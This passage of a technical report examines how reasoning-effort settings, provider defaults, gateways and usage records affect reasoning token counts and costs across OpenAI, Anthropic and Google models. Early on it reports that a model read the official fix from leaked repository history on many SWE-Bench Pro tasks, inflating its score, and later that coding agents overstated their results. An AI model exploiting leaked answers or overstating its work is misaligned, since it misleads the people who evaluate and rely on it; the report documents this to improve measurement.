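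Sun and colleagues also compared which tasks the models solved at different effort settings. When GPT-5.6-sol went from high to xhigh, it solved five new tasks but failed eight that it had solved before. When Inkling, an open-weight model, went from low to medium, it gained 21 GPQA questions and lost 5, for a net gain of 16, with four attempts at each question. In data with four runs per task, the researchers found that such reversals happened about as often as chance would predict, so the losses alone are not good evidence that more effort made the models overthink. Showing that effort hurts on a particular item requires many runs of that item.

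A higher score can also come from something other than better reasoning. In the original version of SWE-Bench Pro, the project files included the history of later changes, and with it the official fix. GPT-5.6-sol read that fix on 15.9% of the tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh. Sun and colleagues then removed the history and restricted internet access:

| GPT-5.6-sol on 44 tasks | low | medium | high | xhigh |
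|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official fix available | 61.4% | 72.7% | 72.7% | 77.3% |
| Official fix removed | 59.1% | 56.8% | 61.4% | 59.1% |

GPT-5.6-sol's 16-point benefit from xhigh effort disappeared. Some other models kept part of their benefit. DeepSeek V4 Flash, for example, still rose from 54.5% at low effort to 72.7% at max. There are only 44 tasks, so each one is worth over 2 points and the exact figures should not be given much weight. But the change in GPT-5.6-sol's behaviour is large, and anyone looking only at scores and token counts would have attributed the original benefit to longer reasoning.

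### When it does not

The best-known evidence against high effort is from Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025). *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* compared two reasoning settings for each of four models on nine agent benchmarks. In 21 of the 36 comparisons, the higher setting did not improve accuracy. The abstract overstates this result as higher effort "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", because the 21 include ties.

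For the three Claude models, Kapoor and colleagues compared no reasoning with "high", which meant a budget of 4,096 tokens, the default in the software they used. OpenAI now recommends reserving far more, 25,000 tokens. The study compared two named levels only for o4-mini. It is good evidence that switching on a modest amount of reasoning did little to help the agents of 2025, but its evidence about the high levels of current models is weak.

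Newer agents mostly do benefit from higher effort. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models as agents in simulated office jobs, each at two effort levels. The benchmark checks whether an agent does what it should and whether it refrains from what it shouldn't do, such as offering a customer something before a manager has approved it. At the higher effort level, the pass rate on checks that required an action rose from 82.1% to 87.5%, and all nine models improved. On checks that required restraint, it rose only from 72.1% to 74.9%. Failures therefore fell by 30% on the first kind of check and 10% on the second, so the average effect of effort across all checks would depend on how many of each kind the benchmark contained.

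*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) found that high effort raised the scores of five models by 2.7 to 5.7 points compared with their default settings, but lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's score by 3.7. The drop was clearest on 28 tasks where the agent had to notice a problem that nobody had assigned to it. Kimi could solve all of these tasks when working alone, but in the team setting it passed 52% of its runs at the default level and 27% at high effort. At high effort it wrote 26% more output tokens per run but made 54 tool calls instead of 89. It concentrated on its assigned task and read less of the shared workspace, where the problem was. Anthropic says that Claude makes more tool calls at higher effort, so researchers can't assume that an effort level has the same side effects in different companies' models.

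*An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) ran coding agents at several effort levels and scored their work on multiple metrics. Raising effort most clearly increased the resources the agents used, while performance improved on only some of the metrics. The agents were often overconfident about their results, and higher effort did not reduce this.

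### Effort against other sources of variation

Token counts vary between runs at the same effort level, so a difference between two levels means little unless it is larger than that variation. In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the variation by sending each of 60 AIME problems to three models six times with an identical prompt. On average, the longest run of a problem used 2.6 times as many reasoning tokens as the shortest.

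The amount of variation depended on the model. For GPT-5 Mini, the standard deviation of token counts across runs of the same problem averaged 38% of the mean, and in the worst case the longest run was 9.7 times the shortest. The standard deviation was 24% for GPT-5.2 and 13% for Gemini 3 Flash. Averaging over many problems reduces this noise. For GPT-5.2, a mean over 60 problems with one run each would have an error from this source of about 24%/√60 ≈ 3% if every problem contributed equally. The actual error would be somewhat larger because the longest problems dominate the mean. Comparing two effort levels can therefore be quite precise over a whole benchmark, but it is nearly worthless on a single puzzle with one run at each level.

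Extreme values make this worse. One user reported over 60,000 reasoning tokens from a Gemini model set to low. A single anecdote can't be used to estimate a rate, but it illustrates that a low setting doesn't guarantee a low count. One response of that length among 99 responses of 500 tokens would raise the mean from 500 to about 1,100 and leave the median at 500.

*The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) shows how the longest responses can affect an experiment. Moon ran 30 AIME problems on Claude Sonnet 5, five times each with effort set to high and five times each with no level set. According to Anthropic's documentation, the default was also high, so the two conditions should have been equivalent. Yet calls with the explicit setting cost 15% more on average, a statistically significant difference. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 139 and 137 correct answers out of 150.

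The median costs differed by only 2%, but the 95th-percentile cost was 30% higher with the explicit setting, so a few long responses seem to account for most of the gap. Naming the level may have some undocumented effect. Timing could also have contributed, because Moon always queued the explicit request first in each pair. If two supposedly identical settings can differ by 15% over 150 calls each, a gap of that size between medium and high is not convincing evidence on its own that the effort level caused it.

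Token counts often differ more between models than between effort levels. Chen and colleagues ran eight models on 11,872 questions, with each model configured to use its full reasoning ability. Claude Opus 4.6 used 24.2 million reasoning tokens (about 2,000 per question), and Gemini 3 Flash used 208.7 million (about 17,600 per question). On one AIME problem about a lottery, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash took a similar approach and both reached the right answer, 116, but GPT-5.2 used 461 reasoning tokens and Gemini 3 Flash used 11,749, about 25 times as many. (The paper's main text gives GPT-5.2's count as 562, which is the length of its visible answer.) The two companies' tokenizers differ, but that could hardly explain a gap this large.

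These gaps are large enough that a model with a lower listed price can cost more to use. This happened in 55 of 252 comparisons in the first version of the paper, and in about a third of 336 in a later version that Moon cites. When Chen and colleagues left out the cost of reasoning tokens, 70% of the reversals disappeared.

Rewording a prompt can have about as much effect as changing the effort level, or almost none. Anthropic gives no figures for how much more Claude reasons when a prompt asks it to think hard. Carlon and colleagues tested several instructions on Qwen3-14B, which had no named effort levels in their experiment. Asking the model to be concise and to prioritise an early usable answer cut its median reasoning length on MMLU-Pro by 37%, from 1,083 to 679 tokens. It also raised accuracy at 512 tokens from 59.7% to 63.5%, partly because the unfinished reasoning was better.

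Stating a token limit in the prompt worked less well. A prompt that combined a limit with a request for concision shortened typical traces by 12–17%, but the number itself had little effect. Raising the limit from 512 to 16,384 tokens increased the median on GPQA Diamond only from about 3,740 to 3,925. In *BiasTrace*, a prompt that told Qwen3 models to rely on the given context and watch for bias raised the average from 440 tokens to 470. Those models wrote about five times as much as gpt-oss-120b at medium effort on the same questions, so the choice of model affected length there far more than the prompt did.

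The age of a problem can affect the token count more than the effort setting does. In preliminary tests at low effort, Moon found that Claude Sonnet 5 correctly answered two problems from the 2025 AIME with about 10 output tokens each, too few to work through them. On the problems in the same positions in the 2026 exam, which took place after the model's training data ended, it used 755 and 1,627 tokens. Moon takes this as a sign that the model had memorised the older answers, though two pairs of problems are too few to prove it.

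## Default settings, and how to know which setting a run used

All these comparisons depend on knowing which effort level each run used. Many scripts don't set one, so the provider applies a default. Defaults differ between models and products, and companies sometimes change them, so "we used default settings" does not describe a fixed condition.

### Defaults by model

The table below gives the defaults as of December 2026 for requests sent directly to a company's API, the interface through which programs use a model. Most entries come from the developer documentation of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Those for GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro come from Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type*, which covers the OpenAI models that Microsoft offers its customers. The entry for GPT-5.1 comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5.1*, and the one for GPT-6.1 Terra comes from OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*.

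| Company | Models | Default effort |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 and earlier reasoning models | medium |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 Pro | high (the only level it accepts) |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1 | none |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | medium |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 5; Sonnet 4.6, 5 and 5.5; Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | high |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5 | medium |
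| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash | no named level; the model adjusts to the request |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | no reasoning |
| Google | Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro | high |
| Google | Gemini 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash | medium |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | minimal |

Documented defaults are missing for some of the newest models. OpenAI's guides don't list one for GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra or GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* recommends medium as a starting point for new projects, but doesn't specify which level is used when a request leaves it out. Google's list has no entry for Gemini 4.

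A new model's default can be higher or lower than its predecessor's. OpenAI changed its default from medium to none with GPT-5.1, and GPT-5.5 defaults to medium again. Anthropic warns that a request that doesn't set an effort level runs one level lower on Claude Opus 5.5 than on Opus 5. Defaults can also differ between models from the same company. Someone who runs Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash without setting a level gets one model at high and the other at medium, and can't tell how much of any difference in token counts comes from the models themselves.

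Companies choose defaults for their customers rather than for researchers. Hallie describes Claude's default as the level that uses as many tokens as most people would want for a task. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.1 for developers* (2025) describes the "none" setting as ideal for applications that need fast responses.

The default may also differ from the level used for a model's published scores. The same OpenAI announcement reports that GPT-5.1 scored 94.0% on the 2025 AIME and 76.3% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs. OpenAI measured both at high effort. A researcher who tried to reproduce these scores without setting a level would have tested the model with no reasoning.

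### A script that omits the setting

Suppose a research group has a script that sends 200 logic puzzles to GPT-5 and saves the reasoning token count for each one. The script doesn't set an effort level, so GPT-5 runs at its default, medium, and averages, say, 1,800 reasoning tokens per puzzle. After OpenAI releases GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the group changes only the model name in the script and runs it again. All 200 counts are now zero because GPT-5.1's default effort level is none.

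The request is valid, so the API returns no error, and the new model runs with reasoning switched off by default. If the puzzles are fairly easy and accuracy falls only a little, the group might conclude that the model no longer needs to reason about them. If the group later moves to GPT-5.5, the default returns to medium and the reasoning token counts rise again. A graph of the three runs would show a sudden drop and recovery caused entirely by the changes in default.

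A column of zeros is at least easy to notice. If the same script switched from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, its default effort would drop from high to medium. Its reasoning token counts would probably fall without reaching zero, which would look just like the newer model reasoning more efficiently.

In Claude Code, a user can ask for "opus" instead of a particular version. Anthropic's *Model configuration* explains that this name currently selects Opus 5.5 through Anthropic's API but Opus 4.6 through Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's platform for AI models. If no effort level is set, Opus 5.5 runs at medium and Opus 4.6 at high. Anthropic changes which models these names select over time, so a script that uses one may switch to a new model and a new default without anyone editing it.

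### Why naming the level is not enough

The group could have avoided the zeros by setting effort to medium in every request. But medium effort on GPT-5 is not equivalent to medium effort on GPT-5.1. OpenAI says it overhauled how it trained GPT-5.1 to think, so that the model would use fewer tokens on easy tasks. As an example, OpenAI asked both models at medium effort for the command that lists globally installed packages in npm, a tool for installing JavaScript software. GPT-5 used about 250 tokens and GPT-5.1 about 50. The newer model's visible answer was longer, so the saving must have come from the reasoning. OpenAI chose this example for an announcement, so the fivefold difference is unlikely to be typical.

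Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Sonnet 5 both default to high effort in the API, but Sonnet 5.5's levels were recalibrated, so the same setting produces a different amount of reasoning on each model. Anthropic advises users to run a new effort sweep (the same items at several levels) instead of keeping their old setting. It also describes medium effort on Sonnet 5 as comparable to high effort on Sonnet 4.6, and says that Claude Fable 5 at low effort often outperforms earlier models at xhigh. These comparisons concern quality as well as tokens, so researchers can't use them to convert one model's levels into another's.

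OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* similarly advises developers moving from GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5 to test both their current effort level and the one below it, because GPT-5.6 can often do as well with fewer tokens.

Two models can also use about the same number of tokens at differently named effort levels. According to Hallie, Claude Opus 4.8 at its default effort uses about as many tokens as Opus 4.7 at its default, with better results. In Claude Code, those defaults are now high for Opus 4.8 and xhigh for Opus 4.7. If Hallie meant these defaults, running both models at the same named level would have made their token counts less similar.

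Naming the level is still necessary so that others can repeat the experiment on the same model. But the names only rank the settings within one model, so two models set to "high" don't necessarily do similar amounts of reasoning.

### Effort as a term in a contract

In *The Price of Thinking*, Moon argues that customers of these companies buy a contract whose terms include the model, the effort level, the output cap, the prompt, the service tier, the prices and the date. Changing any of them may change what the customer gets. Leaving out the effort level also counts as a term, and what the omission means depends on the model.

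Moon collected the documentation for seven models on 14 July 2026 to find out which reasoning effort setting each model uses when a request doesn't specify one. Two days later, Moon sent 19 test requests to check whether the responses matched the documentation.

| Model | Documented effort if omitted | Documented reasoning if omitted | Evidence from the test requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | medium | set by the effort level | Each response reported medium |
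| Claude Fable 5 | high | always on | The response contained reasoning, and the API rejected a request to turn it off |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | high | adaptive | No reasoning, which fits either adaptive or disabled reasoning |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | high | off | No reasoning, which fits the documentation but doesn't prove it |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | no effort setting | not tested | No reasoning |

The Claude Opus 4.8 API has separate fields for effort and reasoning, and a request that omits both runs at high effort with reasoning off. A paper could therefore truthfully report "Opus 4.8 at its default, high effort" alongside reasoning token counts of zero. On Sonnet 5, omitting both fields leaves reasoning on, so a researcher can't assume that all Anthropic models share the same defaults.

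Reasoning tokens in a response prove that reasoning was on, but their absence on an easy question is little evidence that it was off, because a model with adaptive reasoning may have skipped it. This limitation applies to the test requests and to any similar check.

In Moon's main experiment, run on 18 July and described earlier, calls to Claude Sonnet 5 that named high effort cost about 15% more than calls that named no level. Both kinds of call used the same prompt and a cap of 64,000 output tokens, and each call started a new conversation. Moon committed to the analysis before looking at the results, and calculated the uncertainty by resampling whole problems, since five attempts at one problem are not five independent problems.

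In detail, the two forms of request compare as follows:

| | High effort named | Effort omitted |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cost per call | $0.0803 | $0.0700 |
| Cost per correct answer | $0.0867 | $0.0766 |
| Calls with any reasoning tokens | 141 of 150 | 140 of 150 |
| Median reasoning tokens in those calls | 3,359 | 3,133.5 |

Mean cost differed by about 1.0 cent per call, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 2.0 cents. Accuracy was 1.3 percentage points higher with the level named, but the interval ran from 2.7 points lower to 4.7 points higher. Moon warns against concluding that the extra spending had no benefit.

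Anthropic's documentation is probably right that naming the default level produces "exactly the same behavior" as leaving it out, although this result seems to conflict with it. On problem 11, all five calls without a level gave the same wrong answer for less than a tenth of a cent each. With the level named, one call reasoned at length, got the right answer and cost 39 cents, while other calls again gave cheap wrong answers. That one call accounts for a quarter of the extra cost over all 150 calls, which was about $1.55. Chance variation in a few calls could therefore produce much of the gap, and Moon doesn't claim that naming the level caused it.

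Moon also ran each problem once on GPT-5.6 Terra and once on Claude Fable 5, again without specifying an effort level. Terra solved 28 of the 30 at an average of 2.3 cents per call, and Fable solved all 30 at 21.6 cents. Terra ran at its default of medium effort and Fable at its default of high, so the ninefold difference in cost reflects differences in model, price and effort level.

### Defaults in products

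Moon sent requests directly to OpenAI and Anthropic. Many people instead use these models through a product, which can have its own default. For example, Anthropic chooses a default level for Claude Code, which sends that level to the API with each request. The request looks the same as one in which the user chose the level.

In 2026 this allowed Anthropic to change how much Claude reasoned for Claude Code users without changing the model or the API. Anthropic describes the change in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. When it added Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Code in February, it set the default effort to high. Some users found that the model occasionally reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks, and on 4 March the company made medium the default for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

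Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the effort setting easier to see, but most people stayed at medium. On 7 April it reversed the change to the default, which it now calls "the wrong tradeoff". After the reversal, every model in Claude Code defaulted to high except Opus 4.7, which defaulted to xhigh.

Two other changes overlapped with this one or came soon after. From 26 March to 10 April, a bug repeatedly deleted Claude's earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for more than an hour. From 16 to 20 April, an added instruction limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and usually 100 words in its final answer. In one of Anthropic's later tests, this instruction lowered scores by 3%. A researcher measuring token counts in Claude Code that spring could have seen the counts shift several times with the same model and prompt. Anthropic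 had trouble separating the changes' effects, and its tests didn't reproduce the problems at first.

Fortune (2026) reported in April that subscribers on the Pro versions of the Claude desktop app or Cowork, another Anthropic product, could not change the default effort level. The Claude app now has an effort menu that marks each model's default, and users can change the level during a conversation.

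Claude Code and the API still have different default effort levels for some models. With no level set, Claude Sonnet 5.5 runs at medium in Claude Code and high on the API. Opus 4.7 runs at xhigh in Claude Code and high on the API. "Sonnet 5.5 at default effort" can therefore mean medium or high, even for runs on the same day.

Claude Code can also take the effort level from several places. Anthropic gives first priority to an environment variable (a value stored on the computer outside the program), followed by a level the user picks during the session, a level given when starting the program, and saved settings. The model's default applies only if none of these is set. If a colleague once set the environment variable to high on a shared machine, a researcher who starts Claude Code at low effort will still get high effort.

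A saved effort setting may stop applying after a model upgrade. Older versions of Claude Code saved one effort level for all models. That level still applies to Opus 5 and earlier models, but Opus 5.5 ignores it and starts at medium. If someone saved "low" in one of those versions and later upgraded from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, the change from low to medium would by itself raise their reasoning token counts.

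The model may also change during a session. When Anthropic's safety software flags a request to Opus 5.5 as a cybersecurity risk, Claude Code normally reruns it on Opus 4.8 and stays on that model for the rest of the session. It keeps the effort level of the flagged request, so a session that began at Opus 5.5's default of medium stays at medium, although Opus 4.8 normally defaults to high. Researchers studying security tasks could easily average token counts from two models without noticing.

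### Gateways and software libraries

Researchers often send requests through a gateway, a service that passes them on to many companies' models, or through a software library that does something similar on their own computer. Both usually offer one list of effort levels for all models. When a model lacks the requested level, the software has to reject the request or substitute another level.

Doubleword, a company that runs models for its customers, rejects requests for an unsupported reasoning effort level. Doubleword's *Reasoning effort* says the service won't silently change the level. This is the safest behaviour for research, because the experiment stops and the researcher finds out why.

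Other software replaces an unsupported level with a supported one, which may be lower or higher. Claude Code uses the highest supported level at or below the requested one, so xhigh becomes high on Opus 4.6. HexDocs' *Models and Reasoning Configuration* describes a library for OpenAI's Codex models that picks the nearest supported level. GPT-5.1-codex-mini accepts only medium and high, so the library changes a request for low to medium. A comparison of low and medium on that model would therefore run medium twice.

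Nette's library documentation, *Options and Reasoning Effort*, describes how the library maps six effort levels onto Gemini's smaller set, with high, xhigh and max all becoming the same setting. An effort sweep through this library would show token use levelling off at high, which a researcher might mistake for a property of Gemini. If the user doesn't set a level, the library sends none and the provider's default applies.

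When a developer turns reasoning on without specifying a level, as is common, OpenRouter uses medium. This could lower the effort for a model whose maker set the default to high. For models that accept only a thinking budget, OpenRouter converts the level into a number of tokens using fixed percentages, so "high" means a share of a budget on these models but a trained behaviour on others. OpenRouter also publishes a default effort for individual models and suggests that app developers preselect it in their menus. Users of such an app might then send a specific level without having chosen one.

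### When the reported level is wrong

OpenAI's responses include the effort level, which is how Moon confirmed the GPT-5.6 default. This field can be misleading with GPT-6 and later models because developers can change the effort partway through a conversation by inserting a configuration update. The new level applies to every later response until another update replaces it, but OpenAI says the response still shows the level from the original request settings.

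Suppose a conversation starts at low effort, and the developer raises it to high after the third response. The first three responses use 400 reasoning tokens each, and the next three use 4,000 each. The reported level is "low" for all six. A researcher who groups responses by reported level would get a low-effort mean of 2,200 tokens instead of 400. The researcher can recover the correct levels only from the conversation history, where the update appears as a separate item.

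Compressing a long conversation can also cause an error. OpenAI tells developers who trigger the compression themselves to insert the update again afterwards. If they forget, the model presumably goes back to the original level, but the reported level doesn't change.

Other settings can change the reasoning token count while the effort stays fixed. By default, OpenAI's models before GPT-5.6 don't receive their reasoning from earlier turns, but GPT-5.6 models do. The response reports what the model actually used for this setting, so a researcher can trust this field but not the effort field in the same record. From GPT-6.2, editing earlier parts of a conversation can also make the API remove old reasoning. OpenAI warns that the model may then use more tokens to repeat work it has already done. An experiment that edits a tool's earlier output could therefore raise the token count, and the increase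 would look like the effect of a harder task.

Anthropic has a similar feature for changing effort mid-conversation on several recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. The new level goes in a separate message within the conversation, so a log that saves only the main effort setting won't show the change.

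## How reasoning tokens are counted, and whether the count can be checked

A researcher can usually work out a run's effort level from the request and the documentation. For a closed model, the reasoning token count comes only from the provider's usage record. Providers format this record differently, and its numbers can be imprecise or wrong.

### What the usage fields include

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each report reasoning tokens in a separate field. They differ in whether the field for output already includes them:

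| Provider | Reasoning field | Output field | Does the output field include reasoning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | `reasoning_tokens` | `output_tokens` | Yes |
| Anthropic | `thinking_tokens` | `output_tokens` | Yes |
| Google | `thoughtsTokenCount` | `candidatesTokenCount` | No |

Anthropic's example record, described earlier, lists 348 output tokens, of which 312 are reasoning and about 36 are the answer. If a Google model had written the same response in the same number of tokens, its record would list 312 reasoning tokens and 36 output tokens. Google charges for the sum of the two fields, so a script written for Google's records adds them. On Anthropic's record, that script would get 660, nearly double the true total. A script written for Anthropic's records would subtract the reasoning from the output to find the length of the answer. On Google's record, it would get −276, a negative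 length that would at least alert the researcher to the error.

OpenAI's older Chat Completions interface calls the output total `completion_tokens`. Google's OpenAI-compatible interface uses the same name, but not always with the same meaning. In *Question with "Usage" in OpenAI compatibility*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user of Gemini 2.5 Pro got a record with 758 prompt tokens, 102 completion tokens and a total of 1,725. The remaining 865 tokens were presumably reasoning. The user calculated the real output by subtracting the prompt tokens from the total, which gives 967, so the completion count left out about 90% of the output.

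OpenAI's output total also includes formatting tokens that the user can't see. In *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user called VeitB gives the example of a response with 3,000 reasoning tokens and a 300-token answer. OpenAI would bill about 3,300 output tokens, or slightly more with formatting. The extra tokens make little difference there, but they can outnumber the tokens in a very short answer. *Discrepancy in Token Counts Between tiktoken and API Usage* describes another forum user's request for o4-mini to say hello world. The record showed 214 output tokens, including 192 for reasoning. The answer, "Hello, world!", took up 4 more, leaving 18 unexplained.

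Anthropic likewise says that subtracting the reasoning count from the output total gives only an approximate length for the rest. It treats the output total as the authoritative figure for billing and provides the reasoning count for monitoring. When a response is streamed, the reasoning count arrives only with the last usage update, so an interrupted connection could prevent a researcher from receiving it. The researcher should then record the count as missing rather than zero.

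In a long conversation, users can pay for the same reasoning more than once. If Claude's reasoning stays in context on later turns, users pay for it again as input each time. Google's encrypted record of the reasoning also adds to the input when a program sends it back. The reasoning field counts only newly written reasoning, so its total over a conversation is the amount the model wrote and excludes any reasoning billed again as input.

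### Why the summary is no substitute

The length of a reasoning summary is a poor guide to the reasoning token count because it depends partly on how the provider summarises. OpenAI uses a concise summariser for some models and a detailed one for others, and returns a summary only if the developer asks for one. Anthropic doesn't charge for writing the summary, so the summary's tokens don't appear in the usage record.

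In an example from OpenAI's documentation, a developer asks GPT-6.2 Astra for the capital of France at low effort. The answer is six words long, and the reasoning summary is more than 70. A summary of a 20,000-token proof might be only a few times longer. A researcher who compared summary lengths across effort settings would therefore mostly be measuring how the summariser writes.

### Tool use over several rounds

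A model that uses tools may reason, call a tool, read the result and reason again. Each round can produce its own usage record. With Anthropic's API, the developer's program normally sends a new request after each tool result, so it has to add up the records to get the total. OpenAI can also run some tools on its own servers. According to a forum user in *Question about GPT-5.6 API cache read/write token billing*, the server then calls the model repeatedly and returns one record with the combined usage.

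CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics problems, notes that some software records tokens from only the last round of multi-step tool use. Suppose a model writes 900 reasoning tokens before its first search, 500 after reading the results and 100 before answering. The full count is 1,500, but a record of the last round would show 100. The error grows with the number of rounds, so a model that relies heavily on tools would seem to reason very little. OpenAI's pro mode, by contrast, combines all of the model's work on a request into one total.

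The record alone may not show which of these conventions applies. A researcher can check by running one task, saving the usage after every round and comparing the sum with the reported total.

### Counts in steps of 64

Reasoning token counts for OpenAI's o3-mini are multiples of 64. Records from its successor, o4-mini, fit the same pattern. The hello-world request used 192 reasoning tokens, or 3 × 64. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) includes a record of a maths problem that used 2,624, or 41 × 64.

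A reported count of 2,624 could mean 2,561 to 2,624 tokens if the true count is rounded up, or 2,624 to 2,687 if it is rounded down. The error is at most 63 tokens, or about 2.4%, which is much smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

The 64-token step matters much more on easy questions. Two responses reported as 64 and 128 tokens could differ by as little as 1 token or as much as 127. In *BiasTrace*, gpt-oss-120b averaged 24 reasoning tokens at low effort, which is less than half a step. Rounding like o3-mini's would make such small counts inaccurate. Rounding always in one direction also shifts the mean by about 32 tokens. This shift largely cancels out in a comparison between two effort levels of the same model, provided the model reasons on most items, but not in a comparison with a model that reports exact counts.

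The step may also explain some of the 18 spare tokens in the hello-world record. For example, if o4-mini wrote 205 reasoning tokens and OpenAI rounded them down to 192 while keeping the output total exact, 13 of the 18 would be reasoning tokens.

Newer OpenAI models don't seem to have this limitation. *Gpt-5.6* (2026), another thread on OpenAI's forum, includes GPT-5.6 responses with 11 and 13 reasoning tokens. The 461 tokens that GPT-5.2 used on the AIME lottery problem mentioned earlier are not a multiple of 64 either. A study that compares o3-mini with one of these models therefore measures o3-mini's reasoning more coarsely.

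### Converting a count to another tokenizer

Even exact counts are in different units if the models have different tokenizers. OpenAI tells developers who count tokens themselves to use their model's tokenizer. Researchers can get comparable counts for open-weight models by running all the traces through the same tokenizer, but they can't do this for closed models because the traces aren't available.

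Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Thinking-Optimal Scaling of Test-Time Compute for LLM Reasoning*, found a way to estimate the converted count. They wanted to compare OpenAI's o1-mini with models such as QwQ-32B-Preview, an open-weight reasoning model, and chose the tokenizer of the Qwen2.5 models as the common unit. They could read o1-mini's visible answer but not its reasoning. The method uses three numbers:

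- r, the reported number of reasoning tokens
- v, the reported number of visible tokens, which is the output total minus r
- v′, the number of tokens in the visible text according to the new tokenizer

The visible text shows how the two tokenizers compare. Each token in the old one corresponds to v′ / v tokens in the new one. If the hidden text converts at the same rate, the hidden count in the new tokenizer is

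r′ ≈ r × (v′ / v) = v′ × r / v.

Suppose a response has 1,200 reasoning tokens and 300 visible ones, and the new tokenizer divides the visible text into 330 tokens. The rate is 330 / 300 = 1.1, so the estimate is 1,200 × 1.1 = 1,320 reasoning tokens.

The method assumes that the hidden reasoning and the visible answer convert at the same rate, which nobody outside the company can check. The rates could differ because an answer may consist mostly of code or formulas while the reasoning is informal prose, and two tokenizers can produce similar counts for one kind of text and different counts for the other. If the hidden text in this example converted at a rate of 1.0, the true figure would be 1,200 and the estimate would be 10% too high. At a rate of 1.2, the true figure would be 1,440 and the estimate would be about 8% too low.

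The method also fails when the answer is very short. In the hello-world record, v is 214 − 192 = 22, although the text is only 4 tokens long. Converting the reasoning count to the o4-mini tokenizer, which the forum user had already applied, should leave it at 192, but the formula gives 4 × 192 / 22 ≈ 35. The conversion rate is wrong because most of v comes from formatting tokens and perhaps rounding. This could easily happen in the experiments discussed here, since logic puzzles often have one-word answers. Asking for a longer written answer would help, as would estimating the rate once from a large amount of ordinary visible text instead of separately for each response. A reasoning summary can't be used in place of the answer, because the usage record doesn't include its tokens in v.

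Yang and colleagues used the converted counts for a rough comparison. On two sets of competition maths problems, QwQ-32B-Preview and a Gemini reasoning model wrote many more tokens than o1-mini but gained less over comparable models without reasoning. An error of 10% in o1-mini's count wouldn't change that conclusion, but it could reverse a comparison between two models whose counts are 5% apart.

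### One text, several token counts

Two responses with identical text from the same model can have different token counts. A tokenizer always splits a given text the same way, and models learn from text split that way. But a model writes one token at a time and can build a word from unusual pieces. For example, it might write a word as three tokens when the tokenizer would split it into two.

In *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They asked models to translate, spell-check or rephrase short passages from Wikipedia, because these tasks often produce identical outputs across runs. They used 100 prompts per task and ran each prompt 100 times. In one case, two of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's German translations of a sentence about a Brazilian river were identical, but one took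 26 tokens and the other 28 because the model had built the words "südöstlichen" and "Brasilien" from different tokens.

The two open-weight models did this regularly in German. The researchers also found cases in OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models by comparing the reported lengths of identical outputs. They found none in Gemini, but it sometimes split words in unusual ways, so a larger sample might have included some. Where the lengths differed, the longest version of a German text had up to 15% more tokens than the shortest.

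The usage record is correct in these cases, since a model that wrote 28 tokens did make 28 passes. The count can be wrong when someone saves only the text of an open-weight model's trace and counts the tokens later, because the tokenizer will give the same number for both versions. Saving the original tokens avoids this.

The differences may not average out in longer texts. In longer translations, a model that had split a word in an unusual way usually split it the same way again, so a trace that repeats one such word hundreds of times could have a consistently higher token count. But Chatzi and colleagues found the problem mainly outside English, and more often in languages such as Turkish and Swahili. For puzzles posed and solved in English, it is probably a much smaller source of error than the choice of tokenizer, but it is a greater concern in studies that compare reasoning across languages.

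### Can an outsider verify the count?

All of these errors can occur even when the provider counts honestly. Users also have to trust the provider to report what it counted, even though it earns more by reporting a higher number. A single run of OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, used 111 million tokens and cost $66,772. Wang and colleagues assume that hidden reasoning accounted for more than 60% of that cost. If so, overstating the number of hidden reasoning tokens by 30% would add more than $12,000.

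Researchers have proposed several ways to check the count without seeing the trace. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CoIn*, describe a system in which a trusted third party audits the provider. It relies on hashes. A hash function turns any data into a short code, and finding different data with the same code is practically impossible. The first part of the audit checks the number of tokens:

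1. The provider divides the trace into blocks. For each token, it computes two embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. One describes the token and the other its block. Together they form the token's fingerprint.
2. The provider hashes every fingerprint. It then hashes the results in pairs, and keeps pairing and hashing until a single code is left. It sends this code, called the root, to the auditor.
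3. The user selects some tokens at random. The provider reveals their fingerprints, along with the other hashes needed to rebuild the root.
4. The auditor recalculates the root and compares it with the one that the provider sent at the start.

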